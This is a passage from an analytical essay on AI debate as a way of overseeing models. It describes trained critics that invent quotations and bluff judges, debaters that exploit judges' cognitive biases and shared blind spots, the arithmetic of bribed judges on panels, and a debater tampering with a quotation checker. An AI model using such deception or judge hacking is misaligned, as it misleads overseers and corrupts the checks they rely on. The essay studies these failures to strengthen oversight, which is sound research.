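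Wells and colleagues' results show how a badly misled judge can still be useful in training. The proposer's accuracy rose throughout, and with the smaller judge it rose more than it did in training without a critic. Their algorithm compares eight attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose four attempts are right and four are wrong, and the critic has made the judge so harsh that it accepts right solutions 15% of the time and wrong ones 5% of the time. (These figures are invented.) The average reward is 0.10, so on average

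right solutions: 0.15 − 0.10 = +0.05

wrong solutions: 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.05

The critic's abuse lowers every score, but a gap remains between right and wrong solutions, so training still favours the right ones. The same judge would be much less useful for checking finished work, since it would reject 85% of the correct answers.

Wells and colleagues ran each version only once and spent more effort improving the instructions for debate than the instructions for the comparison without a critic. Kenton and colleagues add that the debaters could already solve most of the problems before training, which they think is why Wells and colleagues restricted how much the debaters could reason.

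The critic's behaviour is also a concern when its words never reach a user, because in Kenton and colleagues' setup the model that learns to invent quotations as the critic later answers questions as the proposer. Kenton and colleagues warn that if training rewards a coding agent for altering its tests, the agent may come to behave badly elsewhere. The same argument seems to apply to the critic's bluffing, though their experiment does not establish whether it spreads.

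### Persuasion without corruption

Both teams call the critic's tricks judge hacking. Whether this is comparable to bribery depends partly on how much a verdict moves when nobody is cheating. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured this with simulated court cases. They used fifteen real appeals on which the judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four AI models, instructed to be honest and use no more than 300 words, wrote arguments for both sides. Twenty AI judges, some the same model with different settings, then decided the cases.

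The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, so a judge who cared only about the merits would let each advocate win about half the time. They measured how far a judge departed from this:

persuadability = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two advocates' wins in n cases. If one advocate wins 75 cases out of 100 and the other 25, the result is 0.25, the difference between 75% and an even split. Depending on the judge, the stronger advocates won between 58% and 71% of cases on average. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, its win rate ranged from 63% to over 90%.

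No advocate had bribed or impersonated anyone, and none had the last word after a false concession. In Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges “too persuadable”*, Suttle says "an overly persuadable judge is a bad judge", because it favours whoever can afford the best advocate. But Suttle and Lillis also insist that a judge must be somewhat persuadable, or there would be no point in hearing the parties. The cases had no agreed right answer, so a win for the stronger advocate was not necessarily a mistake.

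It is unclear what persuaded these judges. Advocates given a summary of the arguments from the real case were slightly more successful in all eight comparisons, which suggests that legal substance had some influence. But the AI judges consistently found GPT-4o the least convincing advocate, while neither of the two law graduates who rated the arguments ranked it last. The graduates also often disagreed with each other, so their ratings are an imperfect standard.

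Irrelevant details also affected the verdicts. When Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the parties and their arguments in cases between the strongest and weakest advocates, the winner changed in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the judge. The judge at 58%, a small model with its reasoning set to the minimum, had seemed the hardest to persuade in the main experiment. But it reversed its first decision 82% of the time when the researchers showed it only an argument against that decision. It had looked impartial because it could not tell good arguments from bad ones, so a developer who chose a debate judge for its resistance to persuasion might pick one with the same flaw.

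### Advocacy or corruption of the judge?

In their post, Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney. They accept that it may lie, though real lawyers may not knowingly lie to a court, and say that the protocol would still be working correctly. Yet they describe the critic's capital letters, and its demands that the judge rule against the proposer, as apparent judge hacking. Unlike capital letters, a false claim about step four gives the judge something to check, because it directs the judge to that step.

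There is a good case for treating all of this as advocacy inside the contest. The debaters changed neither the judge's program nor the record. In the 2018 formula, H stays the same function, and the debater has only found a statement to which H gives the wrong answer. The opponent's model can read everything that the judge reads. Courts do not reopen judgments because a speech moved the jury, and Suttle and Lillis's results show that honest advocates sway AI judges too. If every verdict that depended on an advocate's skill counted as corrupt, few would stand. On this reading, judge hacking is intrinsic fraud when it involves lies and is not fraud when it involves only emphasis.

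The opposing case starts from evidence that the same tricks work across questions. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of their problems, skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems more easily than skill at mathematics. They suggest that the judge's exploitable errors may be much the same from one question to the next. An argument that wins regardless of the question has little to do with the matter being tried, much like a bribe to a juror, which works whatever the case. Averaging eight votes does not help much, because it removes the judge's random mistakes but leaves the ones it makes every time.

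The honest opponent's chance to respond may also help less than it seems. In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to reward a critic for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, whether by attacking or defending the solution. A model trained only to classify solutions learned to tell right from wrong reasonably well, but persuading the judge of the truth was much harder, and the critic improved only slowly. The researchers suspect that the judge was too erratic to learn from or too resistant to persuasion. An opponent who knows the truth and has a turn to speak may still fail to persuade such a judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) similarly reports a benefit only when the critic could classify answers better than the judge and the judge checked the criticism.

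Researchers can measure whether a trick is curable, although the curability test does not settle the matter for judge hacking as a whole. They could take debates in which a trick has succeeded, give an honest opponent one more turn to expose it, and ask the judge to vote again. If the verdicts recover, the trick was a curable wrong inside the debate. If they stay the same whatever the opponent writes, argument no longer decides the outcome, which for the developer's purposes is equivalent to the judge having been bribed.

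By that standard, most of the behaviour in these experiments looks closer to advocacy than to bribery. The stronger judge rejected at least some bluffs unaided, and the weaker one did better once the proposer could reply. Emphatic language is harder to classify, because debaters kept using it even when the judge was told to ignore it, and nobody has measured whether an opponent's objection would help. The critic that won almost every debate by writing at length is the clearest candidate for bribery, because the judge was responding to length, which no counter-argument addresses.

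A weak judge would be hard to put in the same legal category as a bribed one, because bribery involves a guilty party and weakness does not. For a developer, the two differ mainly in how to fix them. Bribery calls for better security, while a judge that falls for long critiques needs replacing, retraining or a word limit. The developer also has to reclassify failures whenever the judge changes. The made-up quotations worked in Kenton and colleagues' two-turn debates after they had removed the judge's private reasoning and shortened its decisions, and a developer might do both just to save money.

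## Human judges and panels of judges

Irving and colleagues designed the 2018 debate game for human judges, who have their own weaknesses. Suppose three jurors in the dispute over the unpaid bill all vote for the shop when the customer should win, each for a different reason that the ballots don't show. The first juror owns a shop and distrusts anyone who owes money. The second doesn't share this prejudice but trusts people who use technical terms, so the shop's lawyer, who has noticed this, talks at length about ledger reconciliation. The third took a bribe from the shop.

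Courts deal with the first juror mainly during jury selection. The judge or the lawyers question the candidates, the judge removes those who cannot be fair, and each side may usually reject a few more without giving a reason. A juror's lie during this questioning can be grounds for a new trial. For the second juror, the customer's lawyer can put the jargon into plain words, and the judge can tell the jury what to ignore. If the jargon sways the juror anyway, the verdict normally stands. The judge can dismiss the third juror if the bribe comes to light during the trial, and the court can order a new trial if it comes to light afterwards.

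The US Federal Rules of Evidence reflect this difference. After a verdict, Rule 606(b) generally bars jurors from testifying about how they reached it, but lets them testify that someone put improper outside influence on a juror. A juror may therefore testify that the shop paid another juror, but not that the shop's jargon confused one.

A developer running AI debates has similar options for the first two jurors. Testing judges on questions with known answers can screen out the prejudiced juror, and an alert opponent can help the one who falls for jargon. *Cognitive Science*, part of the research agenda of the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is mostly about judges like these. It lists limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots among the causes of systematic human error, which does not average out because it goes in the same direction each time.

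### Biases planted in one side's arguments

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested how easily a debater can exploit people like the second juror. They used four detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused the innocent person whom readers of the original story had most suspected. Each side presented some facts, made its argument and then gave a rebuttal. The judges had not read the story. The researchers told the debaters not to invent facts, so the manipulation was in how they argued.

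The researchers then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal to exploit one of four biases:

- **Anchoring:** people give too much weight to what they hear first, so the debater keeps returning to its opening facts.
- **Verbosity:** people mistake length for quality, so the debater adds words and an extra supporting reason.
- **Jargon:** people mistake professional language for expertise.
- **Fallacy oversight:** people miss faulty logic, so the debater uses a standard fallacy such as a false choice between two options.

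Six AI models screened the results. A rewritten debate went into the study only if it moved at least one model towards the manipulated side and moved none away. This left 64 manipulated debates and four originals.

Each of 369 people judged one debate and could earn a small bonus by naming the culprit. In the manipulated debates, the biased debater won 59% of the votes. The researchers manipulated each side equally often, so it would have won about half if the manipulation had no effect. They estimate that the manipulation shifted the vote by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the separate biases ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but with about 75 judges for each bias, none was statistically significant.

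Manipulation seems to have helped almost only the side that spoke second. The 72 people who read an original debate chose the first speaker 71% of the time. When the researchers manipulated the first speaker's arguments, that figure was no higher, at 67%. When they manipulated the second speaker's, it fell to 50%. The group that read the originals is small, so chance may explain part of this pattern.

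Judges were poor at noticing the manipulation. About 55% of those who read a manipulated debate reported bias, but so did 49% of those who read an original debate. Only 30% could tell which side the researchers had manipulated. Those judges chose the biased debater less often than the others (48% against 63%). They were still no better at identifying the culprit, because the biased debater was right as often as it was wrong. Judges who said they were familiar with the bias were as likely to follow it as other judges.

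Among the 196 people who explained their choice after a manipulated debate, 62% had sided with the biased debater. Judges who relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time across the whole study, compared with 46% for everyone else, but they still chose the biased debater in 69% of the manipulated debates. In a story about a stolen necklace, one judge discounted the marks that the thief's heels had left in a carpet because the biased debater had put more emphasis on an innocent colonel's large pockets.

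The eight judges who looked for inconsistencies did best, and only two of them chose the biased debater. Telling judges to look for inconsistencies is worth trying, but eight people are too few to show that it works, and all eight had judged the easiest of the four stories.

The study has a limitation that matters for the curability test. When Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's arguments, they left the other side's turns unchanged, so no opponent pointed out the jargon or the fallacy. The 8.6 points therefore measure how well these tricks work when nobody objects to them. An opponent that could respond might do better. The researchers also told the debaters which tricks to use and did not study whether debaters would learn them, although Kenton and colleagues found that training teaches debaters to exploit an AI judge.

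### Correcting people who start out wrong

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results for human judges. The researchers wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known developments in science and technology, and designed the study so that about half the judges held a false general belief about their topic. For example, someone who believes that supersonic airliners never existed will probably accept a false statement about American policy towards them in the 1970s. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of the two statements, in three turns of at most 100 words.

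The study had 507 human participants across five conditions. Among those who judged a debate on their own, accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Another group questioned a single AI system that argued for one of the two statements, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The benefit of having an opponent therefore appears with human judges as well as in AI training.

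The researchers also combined the human judges' answers into panels afterwards. With debate, the accuracy of a simple majority vote rose from 43.1% to 62.5%, and that of a vote weighted by the judges' stated confidence rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result in the study. Most of that gain came from the debate rather than the voting, since individual judges in the pooled data were already right 61.3% of the time after a debate. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy.

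Weighting votes by confidence helps only if confident judges are more often right. They were in Carro and colleagues' data, where judgments with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time. But in the detective study, the most confident judges were right less than half the time, and confidence correlated slightly with choosing the biased debater. Weighting by confidence would give extra votes to a debater that can make judges feel certain.

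Most AI judges showed no comparable gain. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, just short of statistical significance, and the small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The researchers also told models to act as if they held true or false beliefs about the topics. With these instructions, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved significantly, while several others did not. One likely reason for the weak results is that the larger models had already learned many of the facts, which left little for debate to add. AI judges might benefit more from debate on questions they cannot answer from memory.

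### One bought vote

None of the judges in these studies had taken a bribe. The effect of a bribe on a panel is easy to calculate under simple assumptions. Suppose three judges decide by majority, each is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The panel is right if all three judges are right or if exactly two are:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 64.8%

Now suppose that the lying side has bought one judge, who always votes wrongly. Both of the others must be right:

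0.6² = 36%

With five judges, one of them bought, at least three of the four honest ones must be right:

4 × 0.6³ × 0.4 + 0.6⁴ = 47.5%

| Judges on the panel | All honest | One always votes wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 36% |
| 5 | 68.3% | 47.5% |
| 9 | 73.3% | 59.4% |
| 11 | 75.3% | 63.3% |

A panel with one bribed member needs at least eleven judges to be more accurate than a single honest judge. Expanding from one honest judge to three raises accuracy by less than five percentage points, and bribing one of the three then lowers it by almost twenty-nine.

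A useless judge does much less harm. If the third judge tossed a coin, the panel would still be right 60% of the time. If the third judge always favoured the shop, the panel would be right 84% of the time when the shop is right and 36% when the customer is right, which also averages 60%. A judge paid by the shop would vote the same way. But a side has the most reason to pay for a vote when its case is bad, whereas prejudice sometimes helps the honest side.

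The voting rule also matters. American criminal juries must be unanimous, so one bought juror can block a verdict but cannot secure one. Suppose three judges must all agree to approve an AI system's work, and a system that produced bad work has bought one of them. The panel approves the work only if both honest judges are wrong, which happens 16% of the time. Under majority voting, it would approve the work 64% of the time. But three honest judges would unanimously approve good work only 21.6% of the time.

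If judges discuss the case before voting, a bribed judge could influence the others' votes as well as casting its own. In Carro and colleagues' three-judge panels of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answer during discussion 25% of the time, compared with 8% of judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 54% and 5%, and the panels became less accurate. Minority judges with the right answer switched somewhat more often than those with the wrong answer, though in panels of three this difference could be due to chance. So if one judge on a panel of three is bribed and another is honestly mistaken, the third will be under pressure to join them. Having the judges vote separately and in secret avoids this pressure.

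### Judges who make the same mistakes

The figures for honest panels assume that judges err independently. The classic argument for panels is the Condorcet jury theorem, which *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (2022) describes as resting "on a knife's edge". The majority vote of a large enough panel is almost certain to be right if each voter is right more than half the time, but almost certain to be wrong if each is right slightly less than half the time.

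AI judges' mistakes are far from independent. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, tested 16 small models of at most 14 billion parameters on checking other models' answers against an answer key. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time. The researchers formed all ten possible panels of three from the top five judges. If the judges' mistakes had been independent, these panels would have been right about 97% of the time. The best panel scored 89.61%, only 0.06 points above the best single judge, and the worst scored 88.82%. Laddha and colleagues explain that the top judges share most of their mistakes, so a second or third opinion seldom corrects the first.

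A standard formula converts this overlap into a number of independent judges. If k judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation was 0.391, so nine AI judges were worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18

All nine judges were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives a figure of 3.51 for a different panel of ten AI judges, and applies it even to unanimous verdicts. Using models from different companies or changing the instructions did not remove the shared errors.

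Voudouris, a cognitive scientist on the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, argues in the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026) that debaters can steer a debate towards the judge's blind spots. Voudouris proposes a partial remedy, "debate-by-jury", in which several people judge each debate. A jury helps if its members' errors are mostly unrelated, but if they share a bias, combining their votes can amplify the error. Suppose a debater finds a kind of question on which each judge is right only 45% of the time. Even if the judges are otherwise independent, a panel of three is right 42.5% of the time and a panel of five only 40.7%.

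Voudouris, Witte and Akata develop this argument in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (June 2026), which concerns debates that break a claim into smaller and smaller ones. Carro and colleagues summarise the paper as showing that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and as calling for solutions. The paper leaves open how well jurors' confidence tracks their accuracy, how varied a jury should be, whether jurors should confer, and whether to mix people with AI judges. Carro and colleagues' experiments are an early attempt to answer all four questions. Discussion helped only in panels built from different AI models, raising accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% with seven judges. Those judges also played characters with different backgrounds, so the gain may not come from the mix of models.

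Voudouris, Witte and Akata also consider it crucial that a jury holds up in the worst case, on the claims an adversary can steer it towards. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their results show only average performance, because their debaters argued for statements the researchers assigned and could not look for a weak spot.

Shared judgement among honest judges helps a panel withstand a bribe. In the panel of three with one bought member, the verdict is right only when both honest judges are right, which happens 36% of the time if their errors are independent. If the two always agreed, they would outvote the bought judge every time and the panel would be right 60% of the time. No panel is therefore best against both threats, because honest judges who reliably agree offer more protection against a single bribed judge, while judges who differ from one another offer more protection against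 blind spots.

### Is corruption only judge error?

On one view, the three jurors in the shop's case present the same problem, because each returns a wrong answer. A protocol that can tolerate enough wrong answers works whatever causes them. If so, the comparison with extrinsic fraud adds little, since developers could treat a bribe as one more source of noise.

The best support for this view comes from *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025), though the post is about human error and does not discuss bribery. It treats the human judge as a function that answers small questions at the end of a debate and is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, though nobody knows which ones. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her. To allow for the judge's mistakes, Bob may change the judge's answers on any set of questions that makes up at most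 ε of the total. If both sides play perfectly, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that would survive errors on any such set.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob may rewrite ten answers. If Alice's claim depends on a single check, he can rewrite that answer and win. If it depends on a majority of 25 separate checks, and all 25 come out in her favour, she still has a majority of 15 after he rewrites ten. The same rule counters small-scale bribery, because if Alice has paid the judge to answer up to ten questions wrongly, Bob can correct those answers without proving that anyone paid for them.

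This is more than one would expect from the curability test, because it gives an honest opponent a remedy against a corrupt judge inside the debate. But the remedy depends on which questions the 1% error rate covers. If a debate put twenty randomly chosen ordinary questions to this judge, all twenty answers would be right about 82% of the time. However, the debaters influence which questions come up. If the judge's mistakes all concern one unusual kind of question, and Alice learns to steer the debate there, all twenty answers could be wrong while the judge's error rate on ordinary questions stays at 1%. Irving accepts that a low error rate on ordinary questions is not enough for safety.

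Neither way of counting errors solves this. If developers count them over the questions that trained debaters ask, which they can observe, they must assume that people rarely err on questions a dishonest debater has learned to choose. If they count over ordinary questions instead, Bob becomes too powerful. A comment on UK AISI's post gives the example of a debate about whether a particular program ever stops running. Questions about that program are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so Bob could rewrite every answer that bears on it. Alice would then lose even when she was right, unless she could prove her claim without the judge.

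It is also unclear how to set ε. The researcher Wei Dai pointed out in the comments that nobody can measure the judge's error rate on questions with no known answers. Irving replied that teams of experts with more time could check some of them. Another option is to raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly. This would base ε on the system's progress rather than on how often people are wrong, and Irving calls it less than ideal.

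In practice, Bob also cannot write out in advance every answer he wants to change. The post suggests freezing a copy of Bob, called Cliff, and asking Cliff about each question as it arises. Developers could test Cliff on sample questions to make sure he does not reject too many. But Cliff might have to think through much of the debate beforehand, and Irving does not yet know how to avoid this.

Bribery is the extreme case of choosing where the errors fall. A judge who decides 999 debates honestly and sells one is wrong in 0.1% of them. That rate is within almost any tolerance, but the buyer needed only the one debate. Universal Oil Products, for example, did not need Judge Davis to be corrupt in other companies' cases. Every answer in the sold debate may be wrong, which is far more error than Bob's allowance could repair.

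A wrong answer does the same damage whatever caused it, and debates should be able to survive some wrong answers, as the view holds. But the view fails because the bound on errors must still hold after an adversary has acted. A developer can use past verdicts to estimate how often a tired or prejudiced judge errs, but not to predict how a judge who was bribed this morning will rule. If the corruption reaches every verdict at once, the bound fails completely. Someone must also count Bob's rewrites and draw the samples that test Cliff, and a debater who could tamper with either would not need the judge to make any mistakes.

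## Evidence the judge can check

An honest and careful judge can still reach the wrong verdict when important evidence is missing. In the Sixth Circuit's *Demjanjuk v. Petrovsky* (1993), only the government had that evidence. Justice Department lawyers accused John Demjanjuk of being "Ivan the Terrible", a guard who ran the gas chambers at the Treblinka death camp. A federal court took away his American citizenship in 1981, and the United States later extradited him to Israel, where a court convicted him. Since 1978 the department had held statements from two former guards who said the gas-chamber operator was named Marchenko. Demjanjuk's lawyers had asked for all witness statements but never received these. Israel's Supreme Court acquitted him, largely because of guards' statements that identified Ivan Marchenko as the operator.

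The department also had two memos about Otto Horn, a former SS guard who had picked out Demjanjuk's photograph. According to both memos, Horn did so only after noticing that the same man appeared in two sets of photographs, with the picture from the first set still face up. Horn later testified that the first set had been out of sight. The trial judge, who had not seen the memos, found "no aberrations" in the identification. Demjanjuk's lawyers could challenge Horn's testimony but could not produce the memos that contradicted it.

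The Sixth Circuit appointed a judge to investigate, and the judge blamed "a tragic misunderstanding" about what the government had to hand over. The court still concluded that the lawyers' misconduct had seriously misled it. Its definition of fraud on the court includes concealment by a lawyer who has a duty to disclose, even if the lawyer was only reckless about the truth. A later Third Circuit opinion requires intentional fraud. Intent matters less in AI debate, because a search tool that drops a document by accident misleads the judge as much as one that a debater has sabotaged.

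The Supreme Court of South Carolina (2007) repeated its rule that a lawyer who intentionally conceals documents commits extrinsic fraud. But a party that merely fails to mention facts that would defeat its own claim commits intrinsic fraud, according to a decision from the South Carolina Courts (2004). A similar distinction would suit AI debate. A debater would not have to volunteer the weaknesses in its case, since finding them is the opponent's job, but it must not stop the opponent from finding them.

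### One pixel

Irving and colleagues required in 2018 that any part of a source the debaters show the judge "cannot be a lie". They point out that a debate about whether a coin landed heads or tails is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin.

They built a website to test this with people. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and the judge does not. The debaters can say anything they like and draw rectangles to show the judge where to look, but each can reveal only one pixel per game. The software displays the pixel, so neither debater can lie about its colour.

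Suppose Alice truthfully says that the animal is a cat and that the centre of a small rectangle is its green eye. Bob, who claims it is a dog, cannot admit the eye is there, so he says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each of Bob's lies has to fit the surrounding details, and eventually the two disagree about a single pixel, which Alice reveals to the judge.

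Most claims can be settled without revealing a pixel. If Alice lies about a colour, Bob can reveal that pixel and win, so if he doesn't, he is in effect admitting that she told the truth. Evidence that nobody can fake therefore deters the debaters from lying even about pixels that are never revealed. Irving and colleagues found in informal play that lying was extremely difficult once the players knew the game, but they did not test this formally. The deterrent would fail if Bob could recolour the pixels, because Alice could show a green pixel, Bob could show the same pixel as brown, and the judge would have no way to tell which was real.

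### Verified quotations

For text, the equivalent of the pixel is a quotation that software has checked against the source. In the experiments in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, people debated questions about science-fiction stories that the judge could not read. Each turn could include up to 250 characters of quotation, which the software highlighted in yellow to show that it was genuine. Judges were right 84% of the time after seeing an average of 3.5% of the story. When a single expert argued for an answer that was wrong half the time, judges saw more of the story, 5.8%, but were right only 74% of the time. The researchers suggest that debaters need less evidence because a claim becomes more believable when the opponent fails to refute it, just as a claim about an image does when the opponent doesn't reveal a pixel to refute it.

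In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues used AI debaters on the same kind of question. Their software compared each quotation with the story and marked it verified or unverified. Human judges chose the correct answer 88% of the time and AI judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% when they saw only the question and the two possible answers.

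Khan and colleagues also tested what the quotations contributed. AI judges did worse when they saw arguments without quotations, because the dishonest side could lie more easily. They did best when they saw quotations without arguments, so free prose helped the liar even when the judge also had verified evidence. The researchers kept both arguments and quotations because people find such debates more natural to read.

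They caution that their results apply only where debaters can offer verified evidence. Without it, a dishonest debater could make up another version of the story in which its answer is right. Even with a working checker, AI judges sometimes believed quotations marked as unverified, despite instructions to trust only verified ones. A verified mark confirms only that the quotation appears in the story, and the quotation might be a lie that a character tells.

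### A judge with a few questions

An experiment in April 2026 let the judge check claims against the evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote page-long descriptions of three imaginary continents and 106 questions about them, each with a right answer and a plausible wrong one. Two copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B read the relevant description and debated each question three times, one defending the right answer and the other the wrong one. The judge, which had not read the description, was either the same model or a smaller Llama with 8 billion parameters. After the debate, the judge could ask an "oracle", a third copy of the larger model that had the description, whether the description supported particular claims. The oracle could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

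| Questions allowed | Dishonest side's wins, larger judge | Dishonest side's wins, smaller judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | Not tested |

A few questions made both judges easier to fool. With twenty questions there were no dishonest wins, which is encouraging, but that cell had only 39 debates, compared with 318 in each of the others. Even if the true rate were still 5.3%, 39 debates would produce no dishonest wins about one time in eight.

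The experimenter read the debates in which questions had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. With the larger judge, about 60% of these errors occurred because the oracle wrongly denied a true, or roughly true, claim by the honest debater. In one case, the judge asked whether a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The description included the payment but nothing about a dispute, so the oracle should have replied "not addressed", but it answered no. With the smaller judge, about 80% of the errors occurred because the oracle confirmed a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater, and the judge took this as support for the wrong answer.

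The honest debater could have explained either of the oracle's mistakes in a sentence, but the judge asked the oracle its questions after the debate had ended. Nobody had tampered with the oracle, but the rules left no way to correct its errors. One more debate turn might allow a correction, if the judge were willing to believe a debater over the oracle.

The larger judge did surprisingly well with no questions, given Khan and colleagues' warning about invented stories. This is probably because the dishonest debaters did not invent much. In a published debate about whether a blockade had strengthened a country's economy, the honest side said that the country's iron output had overtaken its former bronze output and that its rival had lost 60% of its toll revenue. The dishonest side accepted both facts and argued that they mattered less than they seemed. A debater willing to deny the figures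 might have done better against a judge who could not check them.

### Criticism as testimony

The judge in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* could see the whole problem and the proposed answer, so it always had something to check. The tasks were programming problems and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which involve working out a rule from coloured grids. A stronger model proposed an answer, and a second copy of that model acted as a critic that could agree or disagree. In the comparison condition, the proposer argued alone.

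The researchers scored judges with macro-F1, which averages a score for recognising right answers and one for recognising wrong answers. A judge that approves everything scores low on this measure, as it does on the Matthews coefficient. The researchers also reviewed correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the answer itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with debate (points) | Judge checked, proposer alone | Judge checked, debate |
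|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The last two changes are too small to distinguish from zero. In those pairings, the judges treated the criticism as testimony and summarised what each side had said, often without examining the answer in front of them. The gpt-oss judge checked only 16% of the time when it saw the critic's opening statement without the later exchanges.

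The critics in these two pairings were also no better than the judges at telling right answers from wrong ones, so closer checking might not have helped much. Five pairings are too few to show which problem mattered more. But the critic's advantage over the judge clearly matters. When the researchers replaced the 35B judge with the 122B model, the gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the larger judge was already good at assessing answers on its own. The 14.0-point gain also depended partly on the judge's instructions, since simpler ones reduced it to 7.3.

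Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, who ran the study, added mathematics problems in a June 2026 post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, and found that debate helped in five of eight pairings. However, they now think judges are probably "just rubber stamping" what the critic says. On code, the 35B judge's recall, a measure of how often it classified answers correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong, even though this judge had appeared to check its work in 98% of the correct debate verdicts that the researchers reviewed.

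Part of the drop may simply be because questions that mislead the critic are probably harder for the judge too. The judge and critic also came from the same family of models, so they may share blind spots. Still, a judge can write out a calculation while following the critic's reasoning to the wrong conclusion. These critics could agree with a correct answer and weren't rewarded in training for winning, so they had little incentive to exploit such a judge, but a critic trained to win might do so.

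### A false quotation and a corrupted checker

Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, argue about whether the captain in a story survived an explosion on his ship. Alice quotes a sentence that says he had left the day before. Bob makes up a quotation that puts the captain on board, much as the critics in Kenton and colleagues' experiments learned to do.

If the checker works, it marks Alice's sentence as verified and Bob's as unverified. Alice can also tell the judge that Bob's sentence is not in the story. The judge may believe Bob anyway, but Alice had a fair chance to expose him, so this is a lie inside the debate.

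Now suppose Bob has tampered with the checker so that it verifies his sentence. Alice makes the same objection, but the judge has instructions to trust the checker, so her true statement looks like a lie. Any other quotation she offers as proof has to pass through the same checker. This is collateral corruption, even though Bob's false sentence is the same as before.

Some invented numbers show how much damage the tampering does. Suppose half of all quotations are fake, and a working checker verifies 99% of genuine ones and 1% of fakes. The probability that a verified quotation is genuine is

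0.99 / (0.99 + 0.01) = 99%

If the checker verifies every fake, the probability falls to

0.99 / (0.99 + 1) ≈ 50%

The mark now contains no useful information, but a judge who does not know about the tampering still thinks the mark is right 99% of the time. The judge would be better off with no checker, because it would then know that it had to choose between Alice's word and Bob's.

Bob could also leave the checker alone and add his sentence to the stored copy of the story. The checker, though working correctly, would then verify the forged sentence. If Alice had an untouched copy that the judge could consult, she could expose the forgery, and the wrong would be curable again. The classification therefore depends on whether Alice can direct the judge to evidence that Bob can't tamper with.

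### Evidence that neither side shows

A checker is no help with evidence that never reaches the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, the honest debater failed to present important evidence in 46% of the debates that the judge got wrong. Khan and colleagues also found that human judges' errors came most often from weak arguments on the honest side, usually because of poorly chosen quotations. These omissions are curable, since both debaters had the whole story and the honest one could have quoted the right passage. When a lone expert argued for the wrong answer, nobody else could supply what the expert left out. Judges failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest expert in 52% of the wrong verdicts in that condition. (Both percentages come from only about 25 wrong verdicts.)

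Sometimes a debate's rules exclude the evidence that would refute a lie. In Irving and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits, the debaters could reveal only the lit pixels of a white digit on a black background. The most successful lies were claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9, such as the claim that a 5 was an 8. Most of a 5's strokes fit inside an 8, so its lit pixels do little to refute the lie. The honest player could have refuted it by showing a dark pixel where an 8 should have a stroke, but the rules did not allow this. The lie was therefore very hard to expose, even though every pixel the judge saw was genuine. The remedy is to let debaters reveal dark pixels too.

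Evidence that would hurt both sides is harder to handle. Suppose the question is why the captain left the ship, and each debater has to defend a different reason, but in the story he never left. The passage that proves this would defeat both debaters, so neither has a reason to quote it, even if they haven't agreed to stay silent. This can happen in practice, since about 13% of the wrong verdicts in the human debates involved a question with a false premise or a plainly wrong answer key.

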